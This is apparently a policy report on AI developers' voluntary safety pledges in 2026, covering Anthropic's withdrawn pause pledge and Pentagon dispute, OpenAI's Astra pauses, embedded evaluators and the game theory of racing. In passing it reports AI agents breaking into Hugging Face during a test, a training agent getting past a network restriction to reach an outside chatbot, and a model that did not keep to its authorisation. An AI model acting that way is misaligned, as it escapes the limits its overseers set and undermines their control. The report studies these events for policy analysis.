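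Companies often don't know how long a delay will last, but a fixed review date can still make the delay affordable. Suppose each month of delay costs $500m, withdrawing costs $2,520m, and the safeguards are equally likely to take two months or twelve. Waiting as long as necessary would cost $3,500m on average, which is more than withdrawing at once. If the company instead waits two months and withdraws only if the safeguards aren't ready, it spends $1,000m on the delay and has a 50% chance of spending another $2,520m. That averages $2,260m, which is less than withdrawing at once.

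### Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful uses". This would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons wherever the law allowed them, and Anthropic would not give up its limits on either. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5pm on 27 February. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Amodei announced the day before that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

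The government threatened Anthropic with more than the loss of a contract. Hegseth could designate the company a supply chain risk, which could lead military contractors to stop using Claude. He could also invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to force the company to comply. The Financial Times reported that officials were considering ending all of the government's agreements with Anthropic, including civilian ones. The first two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

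Anthropic could manage the loss of the military contract alone. Its annual revenue run rate was $14bn that month, so losing, for example, $200m a year of military business would have cut its revenue by about 1.4%. Retaliation could have cost far more. If a supply chain designation had driven away one customer in ten, and those customers were of average size, the company would have lost $1.4bn a year. Anthropic had to answer before it knew which threats the government would carry out, so it could not assume its losses would be limited.

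The other conditions for keeping a pledge were all present. Senior officials were arguing with Anthropic in public, so journalists would have noticed if it had given in. The audience included members of Congress, and several objected to the government's conduct. Senator Chris Van Hollen called the situation "Big Brother on steroids". And a company that sells itself as the careful developer would have found it hard to explain agreeing to help with mass surveillance.

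Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Michael had a serious point, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Many people would prefer elected officials to decide which lawful weapons the military uses. The policy writer Dean Ball saw a greater danger in letting the executive branch use future AI systems without any restrictions, arguing that the United States would then no longer be a republic in practice.

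Anthropic gained public support from the refusal. Shakeel Hashim called its stand against the Pentagon admirable in the same issue of Transformer in which he criticised its withdrawal of the pause pledge. Sam Altman said OpenAI had the same red lines, although he still hoped to reach a deal. This support may have helped Anthropic attract customers and recruits, but its revenue growth that spring had too many other causes to prove it.

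Rivals could also draw a discouraging lesson. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that Anthropic was in trouble only because it had done the work needed to handle classified material. OpenAI hadn't, and the government wasn't threatening it. xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems, which gave the Pentagon a possible replacement for Claude.

Public pressure is a poor explanation for the refusal, because the strongest pressure came from a government that wanted Anthropic to give in. Commercial interest is harder to rule out. If giving in would have cost Anthropic 5% of its sales, or $700m a year, it would have lost more than a $200m contract was worth. But that calculation leaves out retaliation, and a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to seek a quiet compromise. Conviction therefore seems the better explanation, though a wish to protect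 the company's reputation probably contributed.

However, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same week. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that Anthropic would lose its credibility on AI risk if it stopped training while others went ahead. He could have made a similar argument for accepting the Pentagon's terms, because refusing them might only send the work to xAI. One difference is that accepting would have directly involved Anthropic in uses it objected to. Another is that a pause might have lasted for years.

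Since then, Anthropic and the government have agreed on some issues outside the dispute. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. He also noted that a White House accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the accord settles whether the military should be able to use Claude without the two limits.

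### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by finding unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

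On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

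On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the paused work on Astra would not resume until OpenAI moved it to systems that met the new security standard.

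OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model with added protections two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay.

OpenAI slowed down again in September. After an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, the company paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in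 October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

That same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Some of its other steps also went beyond what the Preparedness Framework required, as the table shows.

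| Step | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Astra during development and before release | Yes, once OpenAI had rated the model Critical |
| Slowing work on Astra from 7 August | Probably, although the rating was not yet final |
| Telling the White House about the delay | No |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | Only in part, since the pause was not limited to Astra |
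| Pausing work with tools in September | Probably not, since an incident prompted it rather than a rating |
| Writing safety documentation before continuing a training run | No |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear |

The second answer relies on Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. It also quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case. It succeeded a model rated Critical, so it would presumably have needed the same safeguards. But the reported problem was its tendency to exceed its authority, and the Critical rating measures what a model can do rather than whether it follows instructions. The decision to shelve it therefore probably involved judgement beyond the published thresholds.

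OpenAI has described these costs without giving a dollar figure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases.

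The limits on Astra also hurt customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security flaws. A company that counts only its own lost sales will underestimate how much its caution harms other people.

In return, OpenAI got time to improve its security and could release Astra without openly breaking its framework. It also gained some credibility. Altman presented the August slowdown as something the company had always said it would do, which he could not have done if OpenAI had continued work on Astra unchanged.

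Safety, public pressure and commercial interest all explain the August pauses fairly well. OpenAI had just suffered a serious security failure, and another could have hurt people, brought in regulators and frightened investors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, so OpenAI slowed down without assurance that its main rival would do the same.

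The speed of OpenAI's first disclosure is better evidence of genuine concern about safety than its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The test results were internal, and OpenAI could have debated them for weeks before telling anyone. It might still have spoken early because it feared a leak, especially with so many people watching after the breach. Shelving the model may also have been a commercial decision, because an agent that exceeds its authority is both a safety risk and a bad product for customers such as banks, which would not want it working on their accounts.

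Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary safety policy. OpenAI cited its framework when it slowed work on Astra, which is some evidence against him. It isn't strong evidence, because the first pauses were short and OpenAI might have ordered them after the breach even if it had never published a framework.

### The announcements of 30 November

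On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to an incident.

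None of Anthropic's earlier pledges clearly required the delay. The company had withdrawn its pause pledge nine months before, and Amodei described the delay as part of a voluntary effort to meet a higher standard. So a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic's staff and customers could not have counted on the delay in advance, as they could have if the company had made a pledge they believed.

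The work behind the delay was substantial. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

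Amodei did not estimate the cost in money, but he argued that six weeks matters in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. The loss could be smaller, because some of the security work would have been necessary anyway and better security might prevent a longer interruption later.

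Anthropic can keep earning from the models it already sells while it delays pretraining. It had released two updated models on 9 November. But IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and restricted its own staff's use of another. Those decisions could reduce sales sooner. Smaller research projects continued, which reduced the cost of the delay and probably its effect on progress.

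Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The review date is sensible, but the promise is weak because the company decides what counts as satisfactory. It would be much stronger if Anthropic published the security tests it has to pass before training begins and let an outside evaluator confirm the results.

Amodei made a more precise commitment that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes his explanation that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model first.

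The burden of this pledge is limited. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, it would go without its newest model for eight weeks of capabilities research, and it could use older models instead. However, outsiders would struggle to detect a breach because the research happens inside the company. Anthropic may also have to judge whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project aims to improve capabilities. IANS describes the wait as an experiment, which suggests that the company may revise it.

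Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has accepted less than a quarter of the delay he wants for the whole industry. That is consistent with sincere concern about safety, since a company can bear a longer wait more easily if its rivals have to wait too, but also with wanting credit for leading while giving up very little.

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day. They mainly proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and relaxing the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They pointed to OpenAI's own pause. According to Reece, they also seemed to want Anthropic to join them in sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Unlike Anthropic's delay, these proposals would do little unless other companies took part.

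Both companies gained a stronger argument for regulation because they could point to a practice already in use. Grande (2026) reports in Law360, a legal news service, that the companies' leaders cited their voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules. The companies also have a commercial reason to want such rules, which would impose similar costs on their rivals.

Public pressure could also explain the timing. Amodei and Altman both agreed in September that the industry should slow down, yet The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* noted in early November that their companies were still releasing advanced models. A visible delay answers that criticism. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. thezvi accepts that it sometimes makes such sacrifices, but not always, and adds that circumstances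 sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

The transfer of more than 100 technical employees is the best evidence that safety mattered to the decision, because a company interested only in publicity could have announced a delay without moving them. It doesn't show how much safety mattered compared with commercial interest, since stolen weights would also damage Anthropic's business. If the security work is unfinished in January and a rival has just released a better model, a further delay would be more convincing evidence.

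## Narrowing or withdrawing a pledge that rivals do not match

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, although no rival had agreed to wait with it. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its pause pledge after arguing that stopping alone made little sense. Almost any company with a burdensome pledge can make the same argument, because some rival has nearly always promised less.

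### How the pause pledge changed

The 2023 policy made an exception only for extreme emergencies, and losing customers to OpenAI would not have qualified. Version 2, issued in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and, as Williams and Freund note, invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

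Even some Anthropic staff seem to have treated the pledge as firmer than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says none of them described it as depending on what other companies did. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero.

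Anthropic had by then replaced the policy with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No such commitment |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Same protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required at higher capability levels | Protection recommended to the whole industry |
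| Models that can do AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a similar case only recommended |
| Future safety levels | Safeguards set for two levels ahead | Safeguards set for the next level only |
| Safety goals | None of this kind | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
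| Rivals' better safeguards | No commitment | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy and added the risk of sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place. In this report's terms, it withdrew the pause pledge and narrowed several others.

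Version 3.0 also changed the default. Version 2 required strict safeguards unless rivals failed to adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if rivals strengthen theirs or it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic can't tell what a rival is doing, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas version 2 would have kept the strict ones. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it kept.

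### Whether a lone pause would make the world safer

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that other developers would continue while it paused. Less careful companies might then take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund agree that no company can solve this problem alone. But the argument works only if rivals would overtake Anthropic during the pause, if those rivals are less careful, and if Anthropic does more good at the frontier than slightly behind it.

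The strength of the argument made by Anthropic's leaders therefore depends on how long the pause would last. Their argument is weak against a pause of weeks, because a company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. It is strong against a pause of years, because a company that stops for two years will almost certainly fall behind. Anthropic's leaders feared that the old policy would soon require a pause of that kind.

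If Anthropic keeps up with a careless rival by skipping the same precautions, it becomes less careful itself, and the world gains less from having it in front. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will use worse rivals as an excuse to go ahead however high the risk. He is not reassured by a developer that promises only to be as responsible as its least responsible major competitor. He also thinks that by endorsing the reasoning behind the race, Anthropic makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

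Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. The six-week delay in November is probably too short to meet that test.

Williams and Freund object that if only regulation can stop careless developers from taking the lead, Anthropic should have campaigned for it harder than it had by early 2026. Their objection is weaker now that Amodei is asking for a law requiring companies to wait before using new models to build their successors.

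### How small the marginal risk is

Marginal risk is the risk one company adds to what its rivals already impose. Version 2 assumed that Anthropic's marginal risk would be small if a rival had already released something equally dangerous. Whether that is true depends on the kind of danger.

If a terrorist wants help making a pathogen and a rival's model will provide it, Anthropic's filters prevent very little, because he will use the rival's model when Claude refuses. But suppose each of five companies independently has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one company stops. That company has removed almost all the risk it was responsible for, even though its rivals have changed nothing. Each of the five could argue that its own percentage point is small next to the others' combined risk, but if all of them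 acted on that argument, the whole 4.9% would remain.

The value of a pledge to protect a model from theft depends partly on whether rivals match it. A foreign government can steal from whichever developer has the weakest security, so excellent protection at one company achieves little while an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. The protection becomes more useful once the company that has it also has the best model.

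A company in the lead therefore has trouble making the argument. Mowshowitz points out that version 2 let Anthropic relax its pledge if another developer was crossing a threshold, whereas version 3.0 lets it cross first, even when the extra risk is large. He thought Anthropic was arguably ahead when he wrote this. The company must now discuss marginal risk in its Risk Reports, and it needs its board's approval if it relies on the argument. These requirements make its reasoning more visible, but Anthropic still estimates the marginal risk itself.

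### The pressure to report a low risk

Karnofsky felt pressure to judge that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because crossing one could have forced Anthropic to stop. The evidence was vague enough that this pressure could affect the judgment. Anthropic says its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are already available.

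Habryka disputes that the thresholds ever decided anything. In his view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they could rewrite the policy if they didn't. If he is right, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would still have forced the leaders to choose publicly between pausing and changing the rules. That choice would have been uncomfortable, and a voluntary pledge influences a company through this kind of discomfort.

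Removing the consequence probably makes honest reporting easier. An employee can now write that a risk is high without worrying that doing so will halt the company. But the warning may then change nothing. Williams and Freund expect that a company reporting an unacceptable risk while still defending a release will attract much less attention than a pause would.

Anthropic could have kept the consequence it had pledged and let outsiders judge whether the thresholds had been met. In February 2026, it argued that broad outside review wasn't yet feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it. By October, six people from METR were working inside the company, so that objection is now weaker.

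### Three options and what they cost

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause when its safeguards were late. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would give it a motive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could withdraw the pledge, explain why and add new measures such as the Risk Reports. They prefer withdrawal because they think honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment it won't follow. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they came to this view slowly.

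For the invented company, pausing costs $2,000m and withdrawing costs $1,440m. The cost of using an escape clause depends on whether people believe that its condition holds. Suppose the company loses 10% of the trust at stake ($360m) if they believe it, and 80% ($2,880m) if they think the clause is a pretext. Using the clause is then cheaper on average than withdrawing only if the chance that people believe it is above 57%. A chance that high may be optimistic when the company itself decides whether the condition holds.

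However, the company pays for using the clause only if it needs it. If there is a 40% chance that its safeguards will be late, and an even chance that people will believe the clause applies, the expected cost is $648m, compared with a certain $1,440m for withdrawing today. A company that cared only about money and reputation would keep the clause. Williams and Freund's preference therefore has to rest on how the clause affects the company's judgement of risk in the meantime. Karnofsky gives another reason, which is that staff can't plan properly around two incompatible sets of safety goals.

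These figures exclude the harm from releasing a model early. On the earlier numbers, the invented company should wait if waiting prevents harm that it values at more than $560m. Suppose it values the total harm at $1,000m, but rivals would cause 80% of that harm anyway. Waiting then prevents only $200m of harm, so withdrawing is still cheaper. If rivals would cause only 20%, waiting prevents $800m of harm and the company should wait. The decision depends on the marginal-risk estimate, so a company that wants to release has an incentive to choose a low one.

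Williams and Freund leave out the option of narrowing the pause pledge. Anthropic considered doing this by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That was right, because the pledge would have looked the same to readers while requiring little of the company.

Capping the length of the pause would have been a more open way to narrow the pledge. If the invented company promised to wait up to one month, keeping that promise would cost $500m. Narrowing would cost less than withdrawing if it lost the company less than 26% of the trust at stake. The public would get less protection than from the full pledge, but staff and customers could count on some delay. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as committing a minimum number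 of staff or amount of money to its safety goals.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has an escape clause that allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

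This trigger is easier to check than the one in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, because outsiders can see when a rival has released a model but can rarely tell when a rival is about to pass a threshold. However, Anthropic promised to press the government for regulation if it used its clause, while OpenAI promised only to announce the change.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival still leaves room for a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk offers more protection in principle, although OpenAI itself decides whether that condition holds. It might allow weaker filters against misuse if criminals could already get the same help elsewhere, but it should not allow weaker controls on a model that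 might escape, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make an escape any less harmful.

A careless rival can lead OpenAI to lower its standards, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains a commitment that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them at comparable cost.

### Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma

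In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Karnofsky strongly denies that AI developers are in this situation. He says that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause by one company alone as an opportunity instead of a warning.

That observation alone doesn't prove him right, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also take advantage of each other's restraint. His claim depends mainly on whether a company would rather have everyone wait or everyone race. The table shows how one company ranks the four possible outcomes in each of three games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

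| Game | Everyone waits | It races alone | Everyone races | It waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In an assurance game, companies will wait if they have good evidence that the others will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, there must also be a penalty for cheating. A company in a deadlock would rather everyone race than everyone pause, so it won't sign an agreement, and only a law or other outside pressure will slow it down.

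Karnofsky's denial makes most sense if he thinks at least one important rival is in a deadlock. A company in third place might see the race as its only chance to reach first, or might not believe the danger is serious. He doesn't name the companies he has in mind, so outsiders can't check. One such company can ruin an agreement among the rest if it is close enough behind them.

Companies can change how they rank the outcomes, for example after a frightening accident. Karnofsky accepts this, and says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a realistic alternative, but he does not want the company bound to pause when it doesn't. But a leading developer's pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, a company that hears the leader say everyone will race has a good reason to start racing.

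### Sanctions for the companies that sign

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study voluntary agreements of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, teams race to be the first to build a dominant AI system. A team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that destroys its winnings. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

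If a disaster is very likely, teams take precautions without any rules. If it is very unlikely, everyone is better off when teams skip them. Between these extremes, the teams would be better off if they all took precautions, but they race ahead without them. Punishing every team that skips precautions solves this problem, but it also holds back useful innovation when the danger is small.

In a model by Han and colleagues, teams choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Other teams or an institution punish those that sign the agreement and then break it, but not those that never signed. In a short race, this produced good results for the whole group at every level of risk the researchers considered.

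The table above helps show why sanctions on signatories can work. Suppose two companies in a prisoner's dilemma sign an agreement that takes effect only if both join, and that fines a company 2 points for cheating. A company that cheats while the other waits now gets 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by waiting. Both companies will keep the agreement, and both will want to sign it, because without it they would race and get 2 each. A company in a deadlock would still refuse to sign, since it gets 3 points from the race and only 2 from waiting.

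The pause pledge had no sanction of this kind. Nobody could fine Anthropic for breaking it, and the company could leave whenever it was willing to lose some trust. Leaving costs the invented company $1,440m, too little to make it wait. The model also assumes somebody can tell whether a signatory has cheated, which is often impossible with work inside an AI company. It describes many teams that gradually imitate each other, whereas the real race has a handful of companies whose leaders read what the others write. Its result supports binding agreements with inspections more than it supports unilateral pledges like the RSP.

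### Raising the alarm or crying wolf

A company that pauses alone might still do some good by convincing governments that the danger is real. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted wider action. But Karnofsky thought that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit staff. He added that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone stop, so a company that has fallen behind may get less attention when it does.

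They disagree partly about what an expensive action can prove. If a company gives up $2,000m to pause, outsiders learn that its leaders believe in the danger, but not that they are right. An official who already trusts the company's judgement may be alarmed, but one who thinks its staff are prone to panic will see the pause as an expensive overreaction. Anthropic could have shown that the danger was real if it had strong evidence, but it had only the ambiguous biology results.

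Habryka thinks people worried about AI risk should have spent the years since 2023 asking governments to slow progress directly, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training. He believes there was more political appetite for direct rules than for conditional ones. Karnofsky says he has seen almost no appetite for limits on the size of training runs. Both are judging from their own conversations with policymakers, and neither offers a way to settle the disagreement.

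The events of 2026 provide a partial test. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the pauses did not make it look deluded. But governments seem to have reacted mainly to the accidents. The White House responded in September with a voluntary accord, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited about 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

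Karnofsky was therefore probably right that a pause in February, before the public had seen any such accident, would not have led to strict rules. After a visible accident, a company that pauses doesn't have to persuade people that something is wrong. So a company could promise in its policy to pause briefly after any serious incident, which is easier to recognise than a capability threshold.

### What rivals matched in September 2026

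On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). By the end of the month, a weaker form of the pledge had spread to Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Their executives joined those of Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

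Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the industry, and the White House had its own reasons to want an agreement. Still, these events are evidence against the claim that rivals never match a safety pledge.

Anthropic began by hiring the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that each company expects to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years. Williams and Freund had asked Anthropic to encourage more organisations to become evaluators, and this investment should help. But Accenture is not obviously independent. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group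 of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to the original pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. METR will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). These terms took some negotiation, and days earlier Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

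OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is real but limited:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that it may publicly explain the limits on its work.
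- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as it sets out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and is expected to assess the company's monitoring as well.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR has broad access to Anthropic's internal systems, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee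 whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these limits and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some of the terms are better than the criticism suggests. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and if the company refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge of 12 September. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, believes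 the company is quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his promise by widening access in later phases. If it leaves the terms as they are and never says it has changed its mind, that will be a silent breach. For now, OpenAI has matched part of Anthropic's pledge, a month later and with tighter limits.

This is only modest evidence about whether rivals would match a pause, because letting in evaluators costs much less than stopping work. Anthropic's planned spending with Accenture averages $200m a year, a tenth of what a four-month delay costs the invented company. Reuters observes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. A rival willing to match this pledge might still refuse to give up a product launch.

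Evaluators could, however, make a joint pause easier to agree on. A company willing to pause if its rivals do needs to know that they have stopped, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. People with METR's access at Anthropic might notice if the company secretly continued a training run, but evaluators whom OpenAI has limited to one run could not rule out that it was secretly conducting another.

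## Who inside and outside the company can hold it to a pledge

When a model is ready before its safeguards, the head of sales may want to release it and the safety staff may want to wait, while the directors may not hear about the disagreement until it is over. Whether the company keeps its pledge depends partly on which of these people can overrule the others, and partly on who outside the company can penalize it for a breach.

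### How a pledge shifts power inside a company

Once a company has pledged to install a filter, a safety researcher can ask the production engineers to help keep that pledge rather than to do her a favour, and she can go to a senior executive if they refuse. At Anthropic, that executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the RSP. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, writes that the officer met regularly with people in many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the weapons filters.

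Some customers wanted exemptions from those filters, and a company under commercial pressure might easily have granted too many. Anthropic had published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff discussed an exemption or a change to the filters, somebody often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the report's next update. The company could still grant exemptions, but staff who favored one needed a reason that would look acceptable in public.

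Karnofsky expects the goals in the 2026 roadmap to work similarly. If a team misses one, the company will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect the failure. These penalties can discipline a manager who neglects the leaders' goal, but not leaders who no longer want it. The RSP did slow attempts to change it. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took him a year.

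### The formal checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have bodies that are supposed to restrain management.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A senior executive | Oversee compliance with the RSP |
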